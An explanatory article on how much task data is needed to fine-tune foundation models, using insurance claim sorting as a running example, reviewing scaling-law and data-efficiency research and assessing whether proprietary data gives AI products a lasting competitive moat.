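# How much data it takes to fine-tune a foundation model for a narrow task, and whether proprietary data protects AI applications from competition

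## Fine-tuning and the claim of a data moat

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), whose examples included the language models BERT and GPT-3. Fine-tuning is one way to adapt such a model. A developer continues training the model on data from a particular task, which changes its weights, the numbers (often billions) that determine its output.

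A company that sells an AI product for a narrow task usually builds on a foundation model that its rivals can also rent or download, so many companies say their private data sets their product apart. A data moat is a lasting competitive advantage from holding data that rivals cannot obtain or replace. Investors have argued both for and against the idea.

People tend to confuse how much data a foundation model needs to do a given job well with whether having more data than a rival wins a company customers. A product may need very little data to work but still improve, and sell better, with more. It may also need a great deal of data and gain no customers from having it.

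### Ways to adapt a model

The running example is sorting insurance claims. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes the contents of a workers' compensation file, which include medical records, adjuster notes, call transcripts, claimant statements and settlement papers. One of the synthetic files created for testing concerns a 34-year-old concrete finisher who fractured a vertebra when a concrete vibrator malfunctioned and he fell onto exposed rebar. The paper lists 36 variables an insurer might want to extract from such a file, including claim severity (minor, moderate, major or catastrophic) and litigation risk (low, medium or high). Suppose an insurer wants software that reads the file and assigns the severity.

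Most of what that software needs comes from pretraining, the first, general stage of training. The developer of a language model gathers a very large amount of text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the model to predict each token from those before it. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Whenever the model gives the actual next token a low probability, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise it. The pretraining text includes medical prose, accident reports and insurance vocabulary, but probably not this insurer's files or examples of where it draws the line between "moderate" and "major".

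The easiest way to give the model that habit is to put it in the prompt. A developer describes the four categories, pastes in a handful of old files labelled with the correct category, and adds the new file at the end. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the pattern from the prompt, with no change to its weights. However, the model has to process the examples again with every request, and only a limited number fit in the prompt. OpenAI's developer guide *Model optimization* lists both limits among the reasons to fine-tune instead.

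Retrieval also works through the prompt. Software finds documents relevant to the claim, such as the claimant's policy or the insurer's handling manual, and adds them to the prompt. This requires a searchable collection of documents but no labels, and a revised manual takes effect as soon as it enters the collection. Andrew Ng, in *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To*, prefers retrieval in most cases where a model needs knowledge outside its training data. He considers fine-tuning well suited to tasks for which nobody can write an unambiguous rule and even people would need many examples to learn. He also finds that it works well for many classification jobs, including coding medical records for health insurance claims.

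Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of an input and the output the model should have given. For the claims sorter, a pair is the text of a file and the word "moderate". The training algorithm is much the same as in pretraining, except that it usually corrects the model only for errors in the output. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) built their pairs from about two million car warranty claims. For each claim, technicians had written notes on the customer's complaint, the cause, and the correction, meaning the repair they carried out. The complaint and cause became the input, and the correction became the output. No one had to label the claims, because the technicians had recorded the answers in the course of their work. The notes did need a lot of cleaning. The researchers removed copied passages and billing remarks, fixed misspellings, spelled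 out workshop shorthand such as "r&r", and dropped notes too degraded to use.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with 50 carefully made ones.

Fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights or train only a small added set. The best-known method for training an added set is *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation, 2021). A language model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix *W*, with *d* rows and *k* columns, and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* (*d* by *r*) and *A* (*r* by *k*), to get *W* + *BA*. It trains *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers, while full fine-tuning trains *dk*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and *r* = 32, the value Mo and colleagues chose, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6%. Training fewer weights saves computing and memory, but LoRA still uses the same labelled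 pairs.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the developer supplies claims and a grader, a program that scores answers. The model answers each claim several times, the grader scores every attempt, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The grader might check the model's severity rating against the one on record, or it might be a second model that marks a written explanation against a set of criteria. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide names two requirements that matter for a claims sorter. The model must already succeed some of the time, because otherwise training has no successes to reinforce, and it must not be able to score well by guessing. With three levels of litigation risk, a blind guess is right about a third of the time, and training would then reward whatever bad reasoning preceded it. Among other remedies, OpenAI suggests splitting the classes into finer ones.

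Continued pretraining trains the model further on predicting the next token, using raw text from the domain. The insurer could use all its stored adjuster notes, labelled or not. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024) describes continued pretraining as a way to teach a model a field's terminology and writing style before training it on task examples. It requires heavy computation and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses abilities it had before.

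Labels can also come from another model. In distillation, a developer runs unlabelled claims through a stronger model and trains a smaller one on its answers. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a dataset as pairs (*x*, *M*(*x*)), where *x* is an input and *M*(*x*) is the stronger model's response. The developer needs inputs and access to the stronger model, but no human answers.

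OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and its remaining customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Developers can still fine-tune models whose weights are public, as Mo and colleagues did with an eight-billion-parameter model on local machines.

### Units of data

Fine-tuning methods use different kinds of data, so the amount needed is measured in several units that can't be converted into one another. For example, a hypothetical claim file could contain 2,000 tokens but only one label, an adjuster's rating of "moderate".

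In continued pretraining, a 2,000-token claim file provides nearly 2,000 predictions that the training algorithm can correct. In supervised fine-tuning, the same file is one labelled example. If only the output counts, the algorithm corrects only the prediction of the word "moderate", and a choice among four categories carries at most two bits of information. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the file is a prompt. If the model answers it eight times on each of three passes through the data, the file yields 24 scored attempts, though training may never reveal the right answer. In a product already on sale, the file may be one user interaction in which the adjuster accepted the suggestion "moderate", either because it was correct or because the adjuster was too tired or rushed to check it.

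A thousand prompts for reinforcement fine-tuning may produce tens of thousands of attempts by the model, while a thousand labelled claims supply only a thousand answers. Even counts in the same unit can mislead, because fifty demonstrations that an expert wrote for the purpose and fifty rows from a workshop's log may not be equally useful. The number of examples needed also depends on which model the developer started from and how accurate the result has to be.

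The units also differ in who can obtain them. Old adjuster notes cost the insurer that holds them almost nothing. Labels require an expert's time, and scored attempts require mostly computing once somebody has written a good grader. A company can collect user interactions only if it has users, and it can do so cheaply if it has many.

### The data moat claim as four conditions

Elk, Whitten and colleagues argue in *Turn Artificial Intelligence into Proprietary Intelligence*, a guide from the consultancy Bain, that proprietary data becomes the durable difference between companies as the leading models become interchangeable. They expect companies that build data moats now to be harder to compete with in three to five years. *Echo* (2026), a paper on training AI agents from the way users refine their work, argues more specifically that a product in professional use meets rare requirements that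 never appear on the internet. According to the paper, training on those requirements improves the product, which attracts more users, who bring more data. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes a similar moat for the companies that make foundation models. Their data arises as a by-product of serving users and nobody can simply buy it, but the paper calls the moat's durability an open empirical question.

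All these versions depend on four conditions.

1. Need: the task requires data that pretraining did not supply.
2. Exclusivity: rivals cannot obtain that data or replace it.
3. Continued improvement: more of the data keeps making the product better.
4. Customer response: customers notice the improvement, and stay or pay because of it.

The data is a moat only if all of the conditions hold. If a foundation model given a page of instructions already sorts claims as well as an adjuster, the insurer's archive adds little, however private it is. If the model can't do this but a rival can license similar files from another insurer, the archive is useful but isn't a moat.

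In *Is knowledge power?*, the economists Hagiu and Wright give a similar list. They write that customer data supports a strong position only if the value it adds is high and lasting, the data is proprietary with few substitutes, and the resulting improvements are hard to copy. The last condition belongs under exclusivity. Suppose usage records show that adjusters want the litigation warning at the top of the screen. A competitor who sees the screen can move its own warning there without seeing the records.

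The kind of proprietary data determines which condition is most in doubt. A fixed archive is data a company has already collected, such as an insurer's closed claims or the legal material that Thomson Reuters owns. Outsiders may find it very hard to get, but use of the product does not add to it, and parts of it go stale as treatments, prices and laws change.

Usage data, the records of what users asked, accepted, rejected or corrected, grows as people use a product. For example, an adjuster changes "moderate" to "major", or a programmer discards a suggestion from the coding tool Cursor. The self-reinforcing cycle in *Echo* needs this kind of data. Above all, it needs the model to keep improving, because the cycle stops once the model learns nothing new from additional records.

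An insurer that buys a claims sorter may connect it to its own policy wordings, reserving guidelines and past decisions. These records are private, but they belong to the insurer, which can usually give them to a competing supplier.

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes two ways a company can use such data to improve its product. Across-user learning improves the product for everyone by pooling data from all users, while within-user learning improves it for one customer from that customer's own history. Usage data can support both, but a customer's private records support only within-user learning unless the customer agrees to pooling. Within-user learning makes it harder for a customer to leave, because a new supplier's product would have to learn the customer's ways from scratch, but it gives the company no advantage in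 winning an insurer that has never used the product.

### What a low data requirement changes

Suppose 200 labelled claims are enough to fine-tune a model that sorts claims well enough for insurers to buy it. Pretraining must then have supplied nearly all of the model's ability, so it needs little private data. That data is also easier for a competitor to reproduce. At ten minutes a claim, an experienced adjuster could label 200 in about 33 hours, and a newcomer can pay for that. But a small dataset can still be hard to get. If the 200 claims have to document a rare type of fraud that only two insurers have ever seen, a competitor may not be able to obtain them at any price.

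Even if 200 examples are enough to fine-tune a model for a task, more may still improve it. The data efficiency curve plots the model's performance against the number of fine-tuning examples, and "200 is enough" describes a single point on it. Beyond that point the curve may be flat, in which case a company with 200,000 claims would gain nothing from the other 199,800. Or the curve may still be rising, as the model slowly learns to handle the unusual claims that appear once in a thousand.

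The data requirement also doesn't show how much customers value extra accuracy. Suppose the larger collection raises accuracy from 94% to 97%. An insurer whose adjusters check every file anyway may not care, while another may pay a good deal for the improvement because it can stop checking small claims.

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) makes a related argument with a simple model. A system with an amount of data *d* reaches performance *f*(*d*), which always rises with more data, though eventually by less and less. A more data-efficient method has the same effect as increasing each firm's data from *d* to a larger amount *g*(*d*), where *g* also rises with *d*. Firms with little data can then reach performance levels they couldn't before, which the paper calls the access effect. But firms with a lot of data improve too,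 and if everyone has the same algorithms, the firm with more data stays ahead.

The value of that lead depends on the market. If the best product takes all the customers, only the ranking matters, and cheaper entry makes no difference. If performance has a ceiling, the gap between firms eventually shrinks, though Tucker and colleagues warn that small differences near the ceiling can still be valuable. They add that the same gain in performance is worth more to a firm with more customers. For a company that sorts ten million claims a year, one extra percentage point of accuracy means 100,000 more correct decisions, compared with 100 for a company that sorts ten thousand.

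## Why pretraining reduces the need for task data

Several research groups have tried to measure how much task data pretraining can replace. They train many models on different amounts of data and fit an equation to the results.

Nearly all of these equations predict loss. For a language model, the loss on one token is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over a test set. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives every correct token 90% has a loss of 0.11. The equations are built from power laws, in which multiplying an input by ten always multiplies the result by the same factor.

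### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, compared two ways of teaching a model to predict Python code. Some models trained on Python from scratch. Others trained first on 24 billion characters of ordinary text from web pages, books and Wikipedia, and then on Python. For each pretrained model, the researchers worked out how much additional Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. They named this amount the effective data transferred, *D*<sub>T</sub>, and found that it follows

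*D*<sub>T</sub> = *k* · *D*<sub>F</sub><sup>α</sup> · *N*<sup>β</sup>

Here *D*<sub>F</sub> is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and *N* is the number of weights in the model, excluding those that encode its vocabulary and word positions. The fitted constants for transfer from text to Python are *k* = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python (about 7,500 lines at 40 characters each), *D*<sub>F</sub><sup>α</sup> is about 9.7 and *N*<sup>β</sup> is about 774, so *D*<sub>T</sub> is roughly 142 million characters. Pretraining on text was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the model received. Hernandez and colleagues' measurements for the same case give a ratio of about 1,000, so the formula can be off by a factor of two even within its intended range.

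Using ten times as many weights multiplies *D*<sub>T</sub> by 10<sup>0.38</sup>, or 2.4, to about 340 million characters. Using ten times as much Python multiplies it by only 1.5, and a hundred times as much by 2.3. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that making the model ten times larger helps about as much as making the fine-tuning dataset a hundred times larger. By the same formula, a model with 400 million weights would need only about 2,300 characters of Python, or about 60 lines, to get the 142 million characters of transfer that the smaller model got from 7,500 lines.

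The exponent α is smaller when the pretraining data is closer to the task. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, α fell to 0.096 and *k* rose to 210,000, while β stayed the same. In the example above, *D*<sub>T</sub> would then be about 545 million characters, and ten times as much Python would increase it by only 25%. So pretraining on related material transfers more, and the amount depends less on how much task data the developer has.

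Hernandez and colleagues also extrapolated to a model the size of GPT-3, about a hundred times larger than any they had trained. They estimated that its text pretraining alone was worth 370 million characters of Python, and that 300 characters of examples would multiply this by 2.8. They call the estimate speculative, but it fits with how much a few examples in a prompt can help a large model.

The law only holds when task data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as at most a tenth of what the model would need to get within 1% of its best possible loss. With more data than that, pretraining could even hurt performance. Their smallest models, with about a million weights, did better when trained from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters of Python. The researchers call this ossification because the pretrained weights seem to adapt poorly to new data, and they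 note that large models may behave differently.

It is also less clear how the law applies to labelled data, because the models learned from raw code, which is closer to continued pretraining than to learning from labelled pairs. For a company deciding whether to collect more data, the researchers suggest fine-tuning on 1% and then 10% of the existing dataset as an inexpensive test of how quickly performance rises with more data.

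### Model size and task data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, did use pairs. They fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 16 billion weights on translation and summarisation, and fitted

loss = *A* / (*X*<sup>α</sup> · *D*<sub>f</sub><sup>β</sup>) + *E*

In this law *X* is the number of weights, *D*<sub>f</sub> is the number of fine-tuning examples, and *E* is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. *A*, α and β are again fitted constants, unrelated to those for Python. A company can use the two exponents to calculate how much more data it would need to match a competitor whose model is twice as large.

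| Task and method | Model size exponent α | Data exponent β | Data needed to match a doubling of model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, all weights | 0.52 | 0.15 | 11 times |
| English–German, LoRA | 0.36 | 0.081 | 22 times |
| English–Chinese, all weights | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5 times |
| English–Chinese, LoRA | 0.31 | 0.025 | over 5,000 times |
| Summarisation, all weights | 0.24 | 0.087 | 7 times |
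| Summarisation, LoRA | 0.11 | 0.03 | 13 times |

The figure of 5,000 means that extra data hardly helped. It is also the least reliable figure in the table, because the largest English–Chinese model had an unstable pretraining run and its results differed greatly from the law's predictions.

Because the two factors multiply, adding data improves a larger model less. For English–German translation with all weights trained, doubling the data always removes about 10% of the loss above *E*, but that loss is smaller in a larger model.

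Zhang and colleagues fitted the law on 8,000 to 100,000 examples for LoRA and 100,000 to 25 million for full fine-tuning, so using it to predict results from 200 labelled claims would be guesswork.

They ran the same analysis with the amount of pretraining data as *X*. In all six rows of the table, the exponents for pretraining data were smaller than those for model size but larger than those for fine-tuning data. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports a different order for image models, with pretraining data first, model size second, and fine-tuning data again last.

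That ranking compares equal percentage increases, which don't cost the same. Doubling a set of 1,000 labelled claims takes another 1,000 labels, while doubling the size of a foundation model can be very expensive for its developer. But a company that sells a claims sorter doesn't pay for the larger model directly. It can get one by switching to a new release, and so can its competitors.

Fits on newer models mostly agree with this. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, combined the two laws for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They counted data from other subjects as a smaller amount of data from the target subject, then applied a power law to the total. The data exponents were 0.051 for following instructions, 0.043 for mathematics and 0.044 for code, so doubling that total removes only about 3% of the loss above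 the floor. These numbers are rough because Li and colleagues fitted five constants per subject to five training runs. *ATLAS* (2025) applies a similar idea to multilingual pretraining, with a learned weight for how much text in one language helps with another.

The most recent language-model fits come from four commercial datasets at the AI infrastructure company Baseten. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights on 5,000 examples from each dataset. Loss fell with model size as a power law above a floor, with exponents of 0.31 to 0.40 for LoRA and 0.40 to 0.51 for full fine-tuning. Tripling the number of examples to 15,000 on two of the datasets cut the loss by about 20% on a leasing task and 8% on a security task. As in the law of Zhang and colleagues, the percentage reduction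 varied greatly by task but was nearly the same across model sizes, which here were 4, 8 and 14 billion weights.

In a particle physics study, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026), pretraining also lowered the loss after fine-tuning at all twelve model sizes, and larger models benefited more.

### The transfer gap

A pretrained model may still need task data because its pretraining was too short, or because no amount of general text contains what the task requires. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, separates the two causes with a law first proposed for image models:

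loss = (*A* · *p*<sup>−α</sup> + *G*) · *f*<sup>−β</sup> + *E*

Here *p* is the amount of pretraining and *f* is the amount of fine-tuning data. *E* is the loss that no amount of data can remove, because the text is partly unpredictable. *A*, α and β are constants, fitted separately for each kind of text. *G* is the transfer gap. As pretraining continues, *A* · *p*<sup>−α</sup> shrinks towards zero but *G* stays constant, so with unlimited pretraining the loss becomes *G* · *f*<sup>−β</sup> + *E*.

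If *G* is close to zero, that loss is close to *E* even with almost no fine-tuning data, so general pretraining can substitute for task data. If *G* is large, more pretraining eventually stops helping, and only task data can reduce the loss further.

Barnett took a model with 2.8 billion weights, saved at 15 points during its pretraining, and fine-tuned each version on 10 to 1,100 tokens of five kinds of text. The last column of the table, calculated from the fitted constants, shows how much raising the fine-tuning data from 10 to 1,000 tokens would reduce loss if pretraining were unlimited.

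| Text | Transfer gap *G* | Irreducible loss *E* | Gain from 10 to 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 0.166 | 1.758 | 0.03 |
| House cat genome | 0.548 | 2.677 | 0.21 |
| Enron emails | 0.595 | 1.373 | 0.21 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 1.367 | 0.43 |
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.570 | 0.538 | 0.84 |

The mathematics papers were newer than the model's pretraining data, which therefore almost certainly didn't include them. Even so, the gap for these papers may well be zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.17.

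The encyclopedia is at the other extreme. GPT-3.5 wrote its biographies of people in an invented world, and a simulation kept the wars, famines and royal marriages consistent across entries. General text can teach a model how biographies read, but not who won the war between the Orilune and the Korvessi. An insurer's archive probably contains both kinds of material. Its medical reports resemble public medical prose, but its unwritten rule for calling a fracture "major" may appear nowhere else.

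The gap doesn't measure only how unfamiliar a text is. The Enron emails were in the model's pretraining data, yet their gap is larger than that of the unseen mathematics papers. The cat genome, which isn't language, has a smaller gap than the statistics textbook. Barnett attributes this to the genome's high irreducible loss, which means the model can learn little from the sequence, so pretraining leaves little unlearned. A small gap can therefore mean either that pretraining already covers the task or that the data has hardly any pattern to learn. Private data wouldn't be worth much in either case.

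Barnett's law implies that a developer with a fixed budget should spend it on pretraining when the gap is small and on task data when the gap is large. The evidence is thin because the largest fine-tuning set was about two pages of text and all the results come from one model size. Barnett suspects that larger models have smaller gaps but did not test this.

### Intrinsic dimension

It is still odd that a few thousand examples can usefully adjust a model with hundreds of millions of weights. Such a model could simply memorise the examples and fail on anything new. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, argue that pretraining leaves very little to adjust. They tested this by restricting fine-tuning to

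*θ* = *θ*<sub>0</sub> + *P*(*z*)

where *θ*<sub>0</sub> is the full list of pretrained weights, *z* is a short list of *d* numbers, and *P* is a fixed random rule that turns those *d* numbers into a change to every weight. Training can alter only *z*, which starts at zero. It is like giving the model a control panel with *d* dials, each of which shifts all the weights at once in its own fixed direction.

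The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of trainable parameters that gives a satisfactory result. Aghajanyan and colleagues count a result as satisfactory if it reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of the answers right, 76.5% is enough. That is a fairly low threshold for a yes-or-no task, where guessing gets half the answers right.

One task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training examples. The language model RoBERTa-Large needed 207 adjustable parameters, and the smaller, earlier BERT-Base needed 1,608. For a similar task with pairs of questions and 363,000 examples, RoBERTa-Large needed 774 and BERT-Base needed 8,030.

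Pretraining seems to cause much of this. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks every 10,000 steps. The dimension kept falling, even though the model never saw the tasks during pretraining. Among existing models, larger ones also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions. The researchers argue that pretraining gives a model reusable features of language, so describing a new task to it takes less information. A larger model has more such features to draw on. The comparison across sizes is suggestive at best, because the models also differed in how they were pretrained.

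A theorem in the same paper links the number of dials to the amount of data:

test error ≤ training error + *O*(√(*d*/*m*))

Here *m* is the number of training examples, and *O* hides a constant. The total number of weights does not appear in the bound. To keep the last term the same, *m* has to change in proportion to *d*, so a model that needs 207 dials instead of 1,608 needs about an eighth as many examples. The guarantee covers only models trained with the dials, and Aghajanyan and colleagues did not prove that ordinary fine-tuning stays within so few directions.

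More recent work has trained far fewer weights. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 numbers in a Qwen2.5 model with about 7 billion weights. Reinforcement fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 numbers reached only 83%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. They think this is because supervised fine-tuning makes the model copy every detail of a worked solution, whether or not it matters. Reinforcement fine-tuning uses a right-or-wrong score, which carries at most one bit of information, all of it about the task. They also found that larger models needed smaller updates to get close to their best performance.

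The size of the gain is uncertain. A second set of results in the paper uses a baseline from earlier work that puts the untrained model at 88.2%, which would leave much less room for improvement. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. Training only 13 numbers still used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem on each of three passes, or 90,000 scored attempts.

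The way the examples are written also affects the intrinsic dimension. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) measures it by fine-tuning with LoRA at many sizes and finding the smallest that reaches a set accuracy. According to *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), the researchers kept the model fixed and varied the reasoning strategy in the GSM8K solutions, and strategies that lowered the dimension also tended to generalise better to new problems. A competitor with fewer but better explained examples might therefore catch up with a company that has more examples but only records the answers.

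### From lower loss to a better product

A model with a lower loss doesn't always give an insurer more correct severity ratings. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks on which earlier researchers had tested language models of many sizes. Scores rose predictably as loss fell on only 18 of the tasks (39%), following a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, scores fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed a noisy trend or none at all.

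The details of a test could also change the pattern. On a set of common-sense questions, scores went up and down in one group's experiments but improved smoothly in another's. On a reading task, which of two pretraining datasets gave better results at the same loss depended on the text researchers used to measure the loss.

This finding undermines the use of a smooth loss curve to forecast how well a product will work. It doesn't refute the fine-tuning laws, because Lourie and colleagues compared pretraining loss with scores from in-context learning, and none of the 46 results involved fine-tuning. The models were also small by current standards.

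*Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in fine-tuning models of several sizes to teach them new knowledge. Doubling the model's size cut the loss by about 16% on test data similar to the training data, but by only 5% on rephrased questions. A claims sorter would face the harder test, with rephrased wording, because adjusters don't all describe an injury in the same words.

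Zhang and colleagues, however, found that loss closely tracked automatic scores for translation and summary quality in most of their settings, with correlations often stronger than −0.9. The main exception was English–German translation when they trained all the model's weights, where the correlation across model sizes was only −0.18.

O'Neill and colleagues compared loss with grades from GPT-5.5, which marked the models' answers against criteria that each customer had helped to set. For the same model, dataset and fine-tuning method, training settings that gave a lower loss usually gave a higher grade. This pattern did not hold between model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but got worse grades. The pattern also did not hold when training ran longer. The loss on new data began to rise after about two passes through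 5,000 examples, but the grades stayed level or improved through eight passes.

A data curve can be misleading. On the leasing task, tripling the examples cut the loss by 20%, but fine-tuning had barely raised the grades because the original model already did the task well. A company looking only at loss would have good reason to keep collecting data.

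## Experiments with small sets of labelled examples

Before paying adjusters to label claims, an insurer would want to know how accurate a model fine-tuned on a given number of labels will be. On tasks with checkable answers, researchers can measure this relationship, called the data efficiency curve, directly. They fine-tune a model on 50 labelled examples, start again with 100, then 200 and so on, and score every version on the same test questions.

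### Early experiments

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, drew such curves for a model pretrained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, a tiny amount by current standards. In their method, ULMFiT, they continued pretraining the model on text from the task before fine-tuning it. With 100 labelled film reviews, the model told positive reviews from negative ones as accurately as a model trained from scratch on 1,000. For sorting news stories by topic, fine-tuning on 100 labelled stories was as accurate as training from scratch on 2,000.

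Howard and Ruder found that a model trained on 100 labelled film reviews could match one trained on 10,000, but only if it also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews. An insurer with plenty of unlabelled claims may therefore have an advantage over a newcomer with none.

Pretraining also helped less when there were more labelled examples. On a set of about 5,500 questions to sort by type, it cut the error rate from 10.67% to 5.69%. On about 120,000 news stories, it cut the rate only from 5.52% to 5.38%.

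A written prompt can also replace some labels, and *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) measured how many. Le Scao and Rush fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million weights, in two ways. One version had a new output layer that started from random weights, so it had to learn what each category meant from the examples alone. For the other version, they turned each example into a text with a gap to fill. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one such text contains a passage on posthumous marriage, the question "can u marry a dead person in france?" and a gap for the correct answer, "yes".

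Le Scao and Rush trained both versions on amounts of data from ten examples up to the full dataset, 1,892 runs in all. They then compared how much data each version needed to reach the same accuracy. If the prompted version reaches 75% with 200 examples and the other needs 900, the prompt is worth 700 examples at that accuracy. Averaged over the accuracies that both versions reached, the prompt was worth about 750 examples on BoolQ and about 3,500 on MNLI, where the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another. But on WiC, where the task is to determine whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, the prompted version needed an average of 424 more examples than the other.

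They also tried replacing answers such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, so that the model had to learn what each name stood for. On MNLI, which has hundreds of thousands of examples, the prompt kept nearly all its value. On a dataset of 250 examples, the prompt's value fell from 90 labelled examples to 12. So when labels are scarce, it matters that the model has already learned what the answer words mean. The claims sorter and any competitor's sorter both have this advantage, because "minor" and "catastrophic" are ordinary English words.

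### Thirty specialised tasks

Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on a much wider range of tasks. Their 30 tasks include sorting bank customers' queries into 77 categories, spotting adverse drug reactions in medical reports, finding sentences in court opinions that overrule an earlier decision, and solving logic puzzles. For each task, they fine-tuned all the model's weights on randomly chosen sets of 50 to 5,000 examples. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly.

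| Labelled examples | Median accuracy across the tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49.2% |
| 50 | 67.0% |
| 100 | 70.2% |
| 200 | 78.4% |
| 500 | 81.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.2% |
| 2,500 | 92.3% |
| 5,000 | 93.7% |

The first 50 examples raised average accuracy by about 18 percentage points, and the last 2,500 raised it by 1.4. Increasing the total to 10,000 examples added only another 0.3 points.

Individual tasks rarely follow the median. Accuracy on some tasks jumps with the first 50 examples, while on others it hardly moves until some threshold and then climbs steeply. On most tasks, it levels off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples.

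To compare the curves, Je and Raffel reduce each one to a single number, the area under the curve (AUC). They rescale accuracy so that 0 is the model's score before fine-tuning and 1 is the best attainable score, which they take to be human accuracy or the best fine-tuned result, whichever is higher. They put the number of examples on a logarithmic scale that also runs from 0 to 1. The AUC is then the average height of the curve. It is close to 1 if a few examples produce nearly all the gain, and close to 0 if the gain comes only near the largest number of examples.

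| Task | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Best accuracy after | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 85% | 90% | 0.17 |
| Tracking objects as people swap them | 20% | 95% | 0.26 |
| Sorting bank customers' queries | 33% | 93% | 0.43 |
| Finding sentences that overrule a decision | 82% | 97% | 0.52 |
| Spotting adverse drug reactions | 47% | 95% | 0.66 |
| Reasoning about the order of events | 25% | 100% | 0.77 |

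A model's accuracy before fine-tuning is a poor predictor of how fast it will learn. Accuracy on the object-tracking and order-of-events puzzles starts at 20% and 25% and ends near 100%, yet one has the highest AUC of any task and the other has one of the lowest. BoolQ and the court opinions both start above 80%, and their AUCs differ almost as much. Across all 30 tasks, the rank correlation between starting accuracy and AUC is only −0.31.

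The AUC does not measure how much fine-tuning can improve performance. BoolQ has the lowest AUC, but fine-tuning improves performance on it by only five points in total, and many companies would be content with the original model.

Part of the early jump may come from learning the answer format rather than the task, because a right answer in the wrong words scores zero. On RTE, a smaller task similar to MNLI with two possible labels, the model scored 26% before fine-tuning. Random guessing would get about half right, so the model probably often failed to answer in the required form. *Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025) argues that adapting a model is mostly a matter of format and that 100 examples are therefore enough. Its experiments used older models and compressed selected weight matrices instead of fine-tuning. If the argument held for every task, all 30 curves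 would jump immediately and then stay flat, but many don't. Where format is most of the problem, though, a clearer prompt might raise the score as much as the first 50 labels.

The measure also requires a believable performance ceiling. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, Je and Raffel report that the model stays below about 75% of human level even with 10,000 examples. They can't tell whether it has stopped improving or would reach human level with far more data.

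### Predicting the curve from 32 labels

Measuring a curve takes thousands of labels, so it doesn't help someone decide how many to buy. Je and Raffel therefore looked for a way to predict the AUC from a small sample.

Their method uses gradients. The gradient for one example is a list of numbers that shows how to change the model's weights to lower the loss on that example. If two claims have similar gradients, training on one also helps with the other. If their gradients are unrelated, the model has to learn each claim more or less separately, and the task will probably need more examples.

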